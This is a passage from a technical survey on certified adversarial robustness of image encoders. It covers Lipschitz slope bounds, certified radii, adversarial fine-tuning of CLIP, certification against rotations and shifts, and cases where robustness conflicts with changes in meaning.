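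Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, proved a guarantee by bounding the slopes of both the encoder and the decoder. A VAE's output is random, so they guarantee only that the reconstruction moves by no more than r with probability greater than p. Suppose the encoder's mean has slope at most b, the decoder has slope at most a, and the spread is a fixed vector σ. The proof has three steps:

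1. An input change of length t moves the mean by at most bt. The squared distance between a code sampled before the change and one sampled after it is then at most b²t² + 4‖σ‖² on average.
2. The decoder multiplies distances by at most a, so the squared distance between the reconstructions is at most a²(b²t² + 4‖σ‖²) on average.
3. By Markov's inequality, the probability that this squared distance exceeds r² is at most its average divided by r².

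Requiring this probability to stay below 1 − p gives a radius that is the same for every input:

t = (1/b) · √((1 − p)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²).

Barrett and colleagues used r = 8 and p = 0.5 in their experiments. If ‖σ‖ is 0.1, the radius is 0.22 when both slopes are 5 and falls to 0.053 when both are 10, because the two slopes multiply. Barrett and colleagues also prove a second bound, which is smaller at these settings.

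With these values of r and p, the guarantee that meaning is preserved is weak. A typical MNIST digit is a vector of length about 9, so a reconstruction could change by 8, almost the length of a whole image, and still count as stable. Huster and colleagues found that about one MNIST image in twenty has a neighbour with a different label within 4.06, so a change of 8 could turn the reconstruction into a different digit. The reconstruction also needs to stay within this limit only slightly more than half the time.

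In tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, successful attacks always required changes larger than the proven radius, often much larger. The slope-bounded VAEs also withstood larger changes on average than a standard VAE. Slope bounds between about 5 and 10 were useful. Below that range, the reconstructions were too poor, and above it, the networks were no more robust than standard ones.

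The bounded networks also spread their codes over a much wider region than a standard VAE did. The slope limits may explain this. A decoder with a slope of at most 5 can produce images 8 apart only from codes at least 1.6 apart, so training pushes the encoder to keep the codes of different images apart.

### Sparse coding and the encoder gap

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, obtained a slope bound from the structure of the encoder. Their encoder describes an input x as a combination of a few patterns, or atoms, from a learned dictionary. With the atoms as the columns of a matrix D, each of length 1, the representation is the vector z that minimises

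½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. A larger λ produces a representation with fewer nonzero entries. A linear head reads the result.

Such an encoder can become unstable when a small change in the input brings new atoms into use. The encoder gap measures how far the unused atoms are from coming into use. The residual, x − Dz, is the part of the input that the combination leaves unexplained. An atom's slack is λ minus the absolute value of its inner product with the residual, which is zero for a used atom and zero or more for an unused one. For a chosen number s, the encoder gap is the (s + 1)th smallest slack, so all but s of the atoms have at least this much slack.

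If the gap is more than twice the length of an input change, the representation moves by at most 1/√(1 − η) times that length. Here η measures how much the dictionary can distort the length of a combination of s atoms. It is zero when the atoms are orthogonal, and it tends to be larger when they resemble one another. The result is a local slope bound around one input, and the certified radius is

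R = min( gap/2, margin · √(1 − η) / c ),

where c is the largest distance between the weight rows of any two answers. The second term is the usual ratio of margin to slope, and the first keeps the change within the region where the slope bound holds.

Suppose λ is 0.2 and four atoms have slacks of 0, 0, 0.08 and 0.15. With s = 2, the gap is 0.08, which limits the radius to 0.04. With s = 3, the gap is 0.15 and the limit is 0.075. However, the bound must then allow for combinations of three atoms, which can make η larger. Computing η exactly is generally intractable, so Sulam and colleagues replace it with an upper bound based on the correlations between atoms. They then choose the s that gives the largest radius.

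On 200 MNIST images, a dictionary of 256 atoms achieved certified accuracy comparable to that of randomised smoothing, without the repeated noisy samples or the small chance of a false certificate. However, no slack can exceed λ, so no certified radius can exceed λ/2. The experiments used λ values of 0.2 and 0.3, which limit the radius to 0.1 and 0.15 for images scaled to a length of at most 1. A larger λ would raise the limit but leave fewer atoms to represent each digit, which can reduce accuracy.

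### Prototype classifiers with a Lipschitz loss

The theorem by Khan and colleagues, covered earlier, requires a stable head and an encoder with slope at most L around the input. A nearest-prototype head is stable by construction, but their training only encourages the encoder to meet the slope bound.

For each training image, the method creates one noisy copy and adds a penalty if the distance between the two representations is more than L times the distance between the two images. The target L was 0.032. The table shows how often noisy pairs exceeded this limit at the end of training, for two penalty strengths. The average stretch is the mean ratio of output distance to input distance over the noisy pairs.

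| Data | Penalty weight | Pairs above the target | Average stretch | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 25% | 0.028 | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 100 | 4% | 0.021 | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95% | 0.081 | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40% | 0.034 | 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
| Imagenette | 100 | 13% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

Even a violation rate of zero would not prove the bound, because sampling can miss the steepest direction. Cemgil and colleagues found that, with their own penalty, randomly chosen neighbours improved robustness only a little, while neighbours found by an attack improved it much more. Khan and colleagues chose random noise because it takes much less computation.

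The penalty helped considerably on MNIST. When PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.20, the penalised encoder with a prototype head kept about 53% accuracy, while every model without the penalty fell to nearly zero. The average Euclidean change needed to alter the answer rose from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10, that average was 0.194 with and without the penalty, possibly because the margins shrank along with the slope, as described earlier.

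The head made a large difference too. With the same penalised MNIST encoder, the attack needed an average change of only 1.79 to fool a linear head, compared with 2.93 for the prototype head. Khan and colleagues also report that the attack in their early experiments mistakenly tried to increase the Lipschitz penalty along with the classification error, which weakened the attack and made the models look much more robust than they were.

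### Adversarial fine-tuning without a bound

Many of the most widely used image encoders are transformers, whose attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant. Adversarial fine-tuning makes such encoders more robust without changing their design. One such method, FARE, searches for the small change to an image that moves its representation furthest from the one the original encoder gave the unaltered image, then trains the new encoder to reduce that distance. This trains the encoder to satisfy the bounded-activation-change assumption directly, without bounding its slope.

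FARE can lose much of what the original encoder learned, especially when it trains against large changes. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, added a limit on how far the representation of an unaltered image may drift from the original:

‖E(x) − E₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ · ‖E₀(x)‖²,

where E₀ is the original encoder and ρ now sets the permitted drift. A small second network learns how strongly to enforce this limit for each image. When the limit holds, the cosine similarity between the image and any text changes by at most 2√ρ. For ρ = 0.1 that is 0.63, a loose limit on a scale from −1 to 1.

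The table shows results for a CLIP encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet to resist changes of up to 4/255 per colour value. Each score is the average accuracy across 13 other data sets, where the system chooses the class whose text description best matches the image.

| Encoder | Unaltered | Attack of 1/255 | Attack of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 44.7% | 37.2% | 18.2% |
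| LORE | 50.2% | 42.2% | 22.5% |

Part of this accuracy does not reflect robust recognition. In PCAM, one of the 13 data sets, the task is to detect tumours in images of tissue samples, half of which contain one. The original CLIP scored 62.3% on it. LORE scored 50.0% on unaltered images and between 48.4% and 50.2% under the three attacks. An encoder that could not tell tumours from healthy tissue would also score about 50%, so the stability of LORE's score under attack is not evidence of robustness. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 46.1% to 17.7%. Fine-tuning on everyday photographs seems to have removed distinctions that matter in other kinds of image.

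LORE did better on familiar data. The larger of two encoders, tested with DINOv2 (a successor to DINO) and a fixed classification head, reached 80.2% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, 73.5% under attacks of 1/255 and 49.6% under attacks of 4/255. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt model from the previous section has 57.0% accuracy on unaltered images. The two models' robustness scores are not directly comparable, because LipNeXt's are proven for changes measured by Euclidean distance, while LORE's come from particular attacks that limit the change to each colour value.

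Measured accuracy under attack often falls when someone tries a stronger attack. Khan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Croce and Hein, who tested 49 published defences with a stronger set of attacks. Accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one defence, and for eight it fell by more than 30 percentage points. Khodabandeh and colleagues used two attacks from that set for their main CLIP results, which makes a large overestimate less likely but does not rule one out. They also prove a theorem about the downside of their drift limit, but it provides no certified radius because it depends on the encoders' Lipschitz constants, which the training method does not bound.

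### What the tests changed in the input

The table compares the six studies by the kind of slope bound, the changes they made to inputs and the premises they tested. Accuracy on unaltered inputs counts as a test of distinctness if the study examined what the encoder had lost.

| Study | Slope bound | Changes to the input | Premises tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghazanfari and colleagues | proven, at most 1 | attacks within a small distance | reading, distinctness |
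| Cemgil and colleagues | none, sensitivity penalised | attacks within a small distance | reading |
| Barrett and colleagues | proven for encoder and decoder | attacks within a small distance | slope, reading (with the decoder as head) |
| Sulam and colleagues | proven around each input | certificates and attacks within a small distance | slope, reading |
| Khan and colleagues | none, steepness penalised | random noise and attacks within a small distance | slope (by sampling), reading |
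| Khodabandeh and colleagues | none | attacks within a small distance, common corruptions | reading, distinctness, nearness in part |

An attack of this kind searches a ball around an image, and the experimenters assume that every image in the ball has the same meaning. This is reasonable for very small balls, but it means the attacks cannot test nearness, which concerns how far apart inputs with the same meaning can be.

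Khodabandeh and colleagues tested somewhat larger changes using ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with common kinds of damage, such as JPEG compression. LORE kept much more accuracy than FARE under these changes, and it outperformed the original CLIP on JPEG compression. But LORE has no slope bound, so this result is not evidence that a bound helps with larger changes.

LipSim shows why a slope bound may contribute little when an encoder compares separate photographs. Its representations have length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. A slope bound of 1 therefore adds no information about two images whose pixel distance is at least 2. Even among the small photographs of CIFAR-10, 95% of images are more than 4 away from the nearest image with a different label. When LipSim gives similar representations to two separate photographs of the same kind of object, this is usually because of its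 training on DreamSim's vectors and human judgements, not its slope bound.

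## Are inputs with the same meaning close together?

Images with the same meaning are often far apart in pixel distance, so the nearness premise fails for that distance. A small rotation, a slight shift, a change of lighting or a new background usually preserves a photograph's meaning but can change thousands of pixel values, even when people barely notice the difference. If a few numbers describe the change, such as an angle or a shift, bounding the encoder's slope with respect to those numbers instead of the pixels can repair the argument.

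### The pixel distance of a small shift

Suppose a 32×32 colour image, the size used in CIFAR-10, has values from 0 to 1, with a black left half and a white right half. Shifting it one pixel to the right and filling the empty column on the left with black changes only the first white column, which turns black. That column has 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 96 values change by 1 and the Euclidean distance between the two images is √96, or about 9.8.

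The largest radius in the LipNeXt results on CIFAR-10 was 108/255, or about 0.42. If the image shifts by a fraction t of a pixel and neighbouring values are blended, the same 96 values each change by t, so the distance is 9.8t. A certificate of radius 0.42 therefore covers a shift of about 0.04 pixels.

The shifted copy is also far away compared with images of other things. Huster and colleagues found that about one CIFAR-10 image in twenty has a neighbour with a different label within 4.58, less than half the distance of 9.8 to the shifted copy.

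This image is idealised, because few photographs contain a full-contrast edge from top to bottom. If an image instead brightens evenly from black on the left to white on the right, shifting it by one pixel moves it only 1.8, which is still four times the certified radius. Shifting it by three pixels moves it 5.2. Small changes in lighting can also exceed the radius. Raising all 3,072 values by b moves the image by √3072 · b, or about 55b, so a radius of 0.42 covers a change of only about two brightness levels out of 255.

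For a task that includes images like the black-and-white one, and where a one-pixel shift counts as harmless, the four premises from the first section can hold only if the classes are more than 19.6 apart, twice as far as the shift moves that image. CIFAR-10 does not meet that condition.

### Where stability under shifts comes from

The slope bound still holds for the shifted image, but it allows the representation to move by up to 9.8L, so if an encoder gives both copies nearly the same representation, the bound cannot be the reason.

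Two encoders with the same slope can respond differently to the same shift. If the black-and-white image wraps around, so that pixels leaving on the right re-enter on the left, the shift now changes two columns, and the distance is √192, or about 13.9. An encoder that outputs the pixels unchanged has slope 1, and its representation moves by the full 13.9. An encoder that adds up all the values and divides by √3072 also has slope 1, but its output does not move, because the shift only rearranges the values.

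Many convolutional networks use the same idea by averaging each filter's results over the whole image, which discards most of the information about where a pattern occurred. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that such averaging made networks much more stable under shifts but not under rotation or scaling. Under rotation, one of the averaging versions was less stable than the unmodified network.

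Training matters too. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested 18 ImageNet classifiers by searching for the worst combination of a rotation of up to 20 degrees, a shift of up to a tenth of the image's width and a scaling of up to 10%. ViT's accuracy fell from 81.4% on unaltered images to 41.2% under this attack, while that of BEiT, a transformer of similar size, fell from 83.8% to 56.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that BEiT's training method may have helped it learn geometry.

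Training against small pixel changes helped much less, barely improving accuracy under rotations and shifts. An Inception network trained this way was 30.6% accurate under the geometric attack, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary version, and it was also 1.4 points more accurate on unaltered images.

### Bounding the slope in the transformation's parameter

A rotation can change every pixel, but a single number, the angle, describes it. Write T(x, α) for the image x after a transformation with parameter α, and treat the representation E(T(x, α)) as a function of α alone. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

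dE(T(x, α))/dα = J_E(T(x, α)) · ∂T(x, α)/∂α,

where J_E is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives. If this product never has a length above M in the chosen range, then

‖E(T(x, α)) − E(T(x, β))‖ ≤ M · |α − β|.

The certified radius follows as before, with M in place of L, and is measured in degrees of rotation or pixels of shift. Wang and colleagues proved that the second factor in the chain rule is bounded for rotation, shifts and scaling with the usual blending of neighbouring pixels, so M is finite whenever the encoder's slope is bounded.

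Bounding the two factors separately does not improve the bound. For the black-and-white image without wrapping, the second factor is 9.8 per pixel of shift, so the bound is 9.8L again. Bounding the product directly can give a smaller bound, because the encoder may be insensitive to the direction in which the transformation moves the pixels. For example, the averaging encoder above has L = 1 but M = 0 for shifts that wrap around.

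### Smoothing over brightness, shifts and angles

M is hard to compute for a large network. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by extending randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the pixels. TSS instead runs the network on many copies of the input, each transformed with a random parameter, and returns the most frequent answer.

Brightness is the simplest case. Adding α to every pixel and then adding β is the same as adding α + β, so an adversary who brightens the input by α only moves the centre of the noise from 0 to α. The radius formula for Gaussian smoothing therefore applies to α instead of the pixels. With a noise level σ of 0.4 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the top two answers, the certificate covers every brightness change up to 0.51. On a 32×32 colour image, that is a pixel distance of about 28, or 67 times the radius of 0.42.

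Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once with some other parameter. Blurring, contrast and shifts with mirrored edges qualify. Rotation and scaling do not, because each step blends neighbouring pixels, and two turns of 15 degrees give a slightly different image from one turn of 30. For these, TSS works in four steps:

1. It rotates the image to many closely spaced angles.
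2. It certifies a small pixel radius around each rotated copy with ordinary Gaussian smoothing.
3. It proves an upper limit on the pixel distance between any angle in the range and the nearest sampled one. This step uses a Lipschitz bound on the squared distance as a function of the angle.
4. If that limit is below every certified radius and all the copies receive the original answer, the answer holds for the whole range.

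The same procedure could work for a network with a bounded slope. The one-pixel shift of the black-and-white image follows a straight path of length 9.8, which 12 balls of radius 0.42 can cover. The slope bound would guarantee the answer between the 12 centres. The engineer still has to check that the network gives the same answer at all 12, because that depends on what the network has learned.

The table shows results on 500 ImageNet images, with a separate smoothed classifier for each transformation. An ordinary network of the same design had 74.4% accuracy on unaltered images, and the last column gives its accuracy under attack. Each TSS certificate has a 0.1% chance of error.

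| Transformation | Range | TSS, unaltered | TSS, certified | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Blur | squared radius up to 36 | 59.2% | 51.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift | up to 100 pixels | 72.6% | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Rotation | ±30 degrees | 46.2% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 50.8% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

Certifying robustness to brightness changes barely reduces accuracy. Certifying robustness to rotation and scaling reduces it much more, because those certificates rely on pixel noise. Under a scaling attack, the smoothed classifier scored 36.4% and the ordinary network scored 49.8%, so in this case certification reduced actual robustness.

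These certificates show only that the model's answer stays the same, not that the input keeps its meaning. TSS certified 80.8% of CIFAR-10 images against shifts of up to 20 pixels. A 20-pixel shift pushes more than half of a 32-pixel-wide image out of the frame and fills the gap with mirrored content, so the shifted image may no longer show the object properly.

### Later methods for listed transformations

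*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) bounds how fast the smoothed classifier's confidence can change as the parameters of an image transformation change. It computes the bound with a numerical procedure that also handles combinations of transformations. For shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction, the method certified 49% of ImageNet images, compared with 28% for TSS. When brightness changes of up to 0.2 were added, it certified 46%, compared with 2% for TSS.

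Other combinations remain difficult. When contrast and brightness changes were combined with shifts of up to 15 pixels, the method certified only 6% of images. Korzh and colleagues explain that wide contrast changes combined with shifts often push the probability of the correct class below one half, and their method cannot certify such images. The method also covers only resolvable transformations, and its numerical estimates have some error.

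Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, give guarantees that do not depend on chance. For each pixel, they compute upper and lower limits on its value as a function of the rotation angle, each made of straight segments. A verification program then checks every image within those limits. With a fixed interval for each pixel instead, the program would also have to check many images that no rotation can produce.

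With this method, Batten and colleagues certified 92.9% of MNIST images over a 30-degree range of rotation, for a network with 99.1% accuracy. They had to split the range into ten parts and verify each separately. On another small network, they certified 48% of images against rotations of 10 degrees without splitting, compared with 20% when each limit was a single straight line. The convolutional networks they tested had at most three layers.

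Wang and colleagues also report "verified" accuracies for much larger networks, such as 58.2% for the large version of BEiT. These figures are estimates, because they rely on sampled slopes instead of proven bounds.

### Changes without a formula

Every certificate of this kind covers only the transformations its designers listed. For each transformation, they have to write a formula, choose a range and judge that the change is harmless within that range. This is practical for angles and brightness, but no short formula describes all possible backgrounds or viewpoints.

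Robustness can extend to kinds of image change not used in training, though without a guarantee. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on blur, brightness, contrast and shifts, then tested them on images with about 20 kinds of damage, including fog, snow and frost, at the highest severity. Accuracy was 67.4% on CIFAR-10 images, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary network, and 21.9% on ImageNet images, compared with 18.3%.

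Whether a change is harmless also depends on the question. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tests how models answer questions about pictures that have been rotated by 30 degrees, shifted or padded. People still recognise the content easily, but according to the paper, rotating or shifting a picture can change the correct answer to a question about where things are. Changes to light and colour, which do not move anything, flipped the models' answers about as often.

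Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, replace the formula with a pair of text descriptions. CLIP, which they use, maps images and texts to vectors of length 1 in the same space. Two descriptions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane in that space. The method rotates the part of the image's vector that lies in this plane by an angle φ, from the first description towards the second, and leaves the rest unchanged. The gap between the scores of any two classes is then

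A · cos φ + B · sin φ + C,

with constants A, B and C that follow from the vectors. Setting the gap to zero gives the exact points where the answer can change. In one example, the answer stayed "gyoza" for 77% of the way and then became "samosa".

This certifies a path through the space of representations, not a set of images. To connect the two, Yang and colleagues assume that matching images and texts lie within some distance δ of each other, a version of the bounded-activation-change assumption. The answer is then safe if its gap over each rival exceeds δ times the distance between the two class vectors. Because the representation has length 1, the gap can never exceed that distance, so the condition fails whenever δ is 1 or more. A δ below 1 requires every matching image and text to have a cosine similarity above 0.5. Yang and colleagues did not measure δ but tested a range of chosen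 values.

They also compared their paths with sequences of real photographs, measuring how much of each path kept its original answer. For cars against changing backgrounds, the two differed by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 21.4 for a method that blends two images. For aircraft seen from different viewpoints, the difference was 26.8 points. CLIP itself had ordered the photographs, so this is not an independent test of whether the paths follow real changes in meaning.

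### How far the representations of foundation models move

A vision foundation model is a large, general-purpose image encoder that many systems use. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far the representations of six such encoders move when images undergo everyday editing or damage. Four of the encoders belong to the CLIP family and two are versions of DINOv2. The nine perturbations were JPEG compression, brightness, contrast, Gaussian noise, fog, frost and three kinds of distortion or blur, each at five evenly spaced strengths.

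Their main measure, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the representations of all versions of an image. All representations have length 1, so the radius lies between 0 and 1. On ImageNet, JPEG compression gave an average radius of 0.084 for a large CLIP encoder and 0.038 for a DINOv2 encoder of the same size. Defocus blur reversed the order, giving 0.108 for CLIP and 0.146 for DINOv2, so neither encoder was more stable overall.

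Liu and colleagues conclude that the encoders are generally not robust, but a radius is hard to interpret without the margin. For an image with a radius of 0.084, any two versions are at most 0.168 apart and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.986. The effect on answers is more informative, so the table shows accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over the strengths, for the large CLIP encoder with text descriptions as the head and for the largest DINOv2 encoder with a linear head.

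| Perturbation | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| Brightness | 66.3% | 85.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 85.7% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |

Perturbations that moved the representations further also tended to reduce accuracy more. Across the nine perturbations, the correlation between the average radius and the average loss of accuracy was 0.92 for CLIP and 0.89 for DINOv2. This supports the inference that stable representations lead to stable answers.

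The study does not show that a small slope makes representations stable. It used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10, which moves a 224×224 colour image a Euclidean distance of about 8 to 39. Representations of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so even a proven slope of 1 would not limit how far this noise could move them, as with LipSim. CLIP nevertheless lost only 2.4 points of accuracy under this noise. The study did not test shifts, rotations or new backgrounds.

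Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the large CLIP encoder on 20,000 images to make its representations more stable under JPEG compression. One term of the training loss pulled the representations of an image and its compressed copy together, and the other, with weight λ, kept the representation of the unaltered image close to the original encoder's. With λ = 1, the average radius on ImageNet fell from 0.084 to 0.06, and accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 68.0%.

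With λ = 0, the radius fell to 0.01, but accuracy dropped to 0.16%, close to chance for 1,000 classes. The encoder may have collapsed towards a constant output. It may also have drifted from the text vectors that serve as CLIP's classification head, which would have ruined its accuracy even if its outputs for different images had stayed distinct.

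## What if a small change in the input changes its meaning?

A small change can turn one handwritten digit into another or replace the main object in a photograph. A Lipschitz bound then makes the correct answer harder to reach, because it keeps the representations of the two images close together. This has happened with handwritten digits, where a classifier with proven robustness matched people's labels on only 12% of a set of hand-edited images. For natural photographs, certified radii are still much smaller than the changes known to alter meaning.

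### The closest pair an encoder can separate

The distinctness premise requires inputs with different meanings to have representations far enough apart for the head. Call that distance m. If x and y differ in meaning, distinctness and the slope bound together give

m ≤ ‖E(x) − E(y)‖ ≤ L · d(x, y),

so x and y must lie at least m/L apart. An encoder with slope L cannot serve the head for any pair closer than that.

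*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) shows an MNIST 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 of its pixels change. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the two images are at most √20, or about 4.5, apart. An encoder with slope 1 cannot increase that distance, so if the head needs the encodings to be 5 apart, the encoder cannot separate them enough, however well it has learned the task.

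Raising L does not remove the conflict, because the separation needed to certify a given radius rises with L, as the first section showed. If the classifier labels both the 3 and the 5 correctly, their certified radii add up to at most 4.5. If the certified radius for the 3 is greater than 4.5, the classifier provably labels the 5 as a 3.

### Different images with identical scores

Invariance failures also occur in networks without a slope bound. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built images that look entirely different from a given photograph but produce exactly the same class scores. Their encoder is invertible, so every output vector comes from exactly one input, and running the network backwards recovers that input. The head reads one number per class and ignores the rest of the vector. The method has three steps:

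1. Encode one image and keep its class scores.
2. Encode a second image and keep the numbers that the head ignores.
3. Join the two sets of numbers and run the network backwards.

On ImageNet, the resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of ResNet-18, a common classifier. A gradient-based search found the same kind of failure in an ordinary ResNet-152. The evidence consists of example images, with no test of how people label them.

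Jacobsen and colleagues blamed cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which rewards a network for making the label predictable from the class scores. Once a few features do that, using the others doesn't lower the loss, even if people rely on them. On MNIST, a second classifier that read only the values the network's classifier ignored was more accurate than that classifier, so the ignored values contained plenty of information about the digit.

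Their alternative loss uses such a second classifier as an opponent. The opponent is trained to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and the encoder is trained to make it fail, which pushes information about the label into the scores. To test this, they added a shortcut to the MNIST training images, either a single pixel whose position indicated the digit or a background texture specific to each digit. They then removed the pixel or shuffled the textures. Every network's error rate was below 1% before that change, and the table shows the error rates after it.

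| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, alternative loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The new loss helped considerably, but the network still got more than a third of the digits wrong after losing one pixel.

A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), gives an example in which the score does have a small slope. The task is to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier compares the length of the first 490 coordinates with a threshold. That length has a slope of 1, and the classifier is almost 100% accurate on ordinary test points. But if a point on the inner sphere has zeros in its last ten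 coordinates, changing one of them to 0.83 moves the point to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's answer, since 1² + 0.83² is about 1.3² and the classifier ignores those coordinates.

### Distances that disagree with people

Tramèr and colleagues describe the problem using a labelling oracle, an idealised function that gives every input its true label or marks it as unrecognisable. A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label, and misaligned otherwise. They prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

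Their example for Euclidean distance uses an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by a distance of 19. Random noise of the same size leaves the bird clearly recognisable. If the image has 224×224 pixels, that noise typically changes each colour value by only 0.05. Euclidean distance therefore treats a strong change to a small area as equal to weak noise across the whole image. In a second photograph, replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry takes a change of 22.

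Misalignment creates a dilemma in choosing a robustness radius. Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different recognisable label. If the distance measure is misaligned at x, some input with the same label as x lies at least ε* from x.

- With a radius of ε* or less, robustness does not cover that input, so the model may get it wrong. This would be a sensitivity failure.
- With a radius above ε*, the model must give the nearest input of the other class the same answer as x. This is an invariance failure.

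The second outcome is certain, but the first may not happen, because a model with a small radius can still learn the right answer for distant inputs from its training data.

### Altering digits within a certified radius

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether real models were so robust that their outputs stayed the same even when an input's meaning changed. They altered MNIST digits so that people would read them differently. They chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which models had become robust to large changes.

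For each digit, their program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits of other classes, picked a close match and moved the original towards it. One version limited how much any pixel value could change, which is a limit on ℓ∞ distance. The other kept the number of changed pixels small. It grouped the changed pixels into regions, tried every combination of regions and used a generative network to select the result that looked most like the new digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

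Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Limit on the change | Method | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (about 26 on average) | program | 55% |
| 0.3 per pixel | program | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | program | 37% |
| 0.4 per pixel | by hand | 88% |

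The limit of 0.4 per pixel allows large changes. An editor can fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4 on a black background. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.4 moves an image a Euclidean distance of 11.2, and some MNIST images are within 4.06 of an image with a different label.

An earlier research group had nevertheless certified a model at this radius, with 87% certified accuracy. On the automatically altered digits, the model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the new human labels only 60% of the time, or 63% according to the paper's detailed results. On the hand-made digits, the model agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof correctly showed that the model's answer stayed the same throughout the radius. But the 87% figure is valid as a measure of accuracy only if the correct answer also stays the same, and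 it often changed for these digits.

Models that resisted ordinary attacks better tended to agree with people less often on the successfully altered digits. A model trained against changes of 0.3 kept 92% accuracy under ordinary attacks of that size. On the altered digits within the same limit, it never agreed with people, while an undefended model agreed with them 33% of the time. These percentages come from few images, but the undefended model also agreed with people more often at the limit of 0.4 and on the digits with few changed pixels.

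Such models can still score well on the standard test set because MNIST contains only centred, cleaned-up digits. Some features predict the label in this set without defining it. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps to identify an 8, and changes of 0.4 barely affect that number. Tramèr and colleagues built a simple model of this. In their model, a change of just over 0.5 can reverse the meaning of an input, but a second feature, which usually agrees with the meaning, reverses only after a change of 1. A classifier that uses the second feature is nearly perfect on the data set and has a larger radius than any correct classifier could have. The wrong feature also gave the larger certificate in the earlier two-coordinate example.

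Rotating and shifting the digits during training made it harder for models to rely on such features. The models then agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still agreed less often than an undefended model.

### Radii on natural images

Robustness forces an invariance failure only if the radius is larger than the smallest input change that alters the meaning. On natural images, certified radii are much smaller than the known changes of this kind. The LipNeXt models described earlier have certified radii of 0.14 and 1 on ImageNet, while replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple takes a change of 19. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict is not yet apparent on complex images, because nobody can train models that are robust enough on them.

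Careful searches have found other changes of meaning that people notice. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used networks trained against small attacks to design changes to ImageNet photographs, and asked online participants to sort the images into nine animal categories. Changes of length 30 altered about 90% of the answers, although random noise of that length does not stop people from recognising objects. The typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130. For many photographs, the smallest change that alters the meaning therefore has length at most 30, which is still 30 times the larger LipNeXt radius.

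On CIFAR-10 the gap is narrower. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that kept 73.7% accuracy when attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255. They examined the 2,629 test images on which the attack succeeded and judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of those, the network and most of the human raters made the same wrong choice. The raters were three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4, so the count is a rough estimate. The raters also made mistakes on the unaltered images, though fewer.

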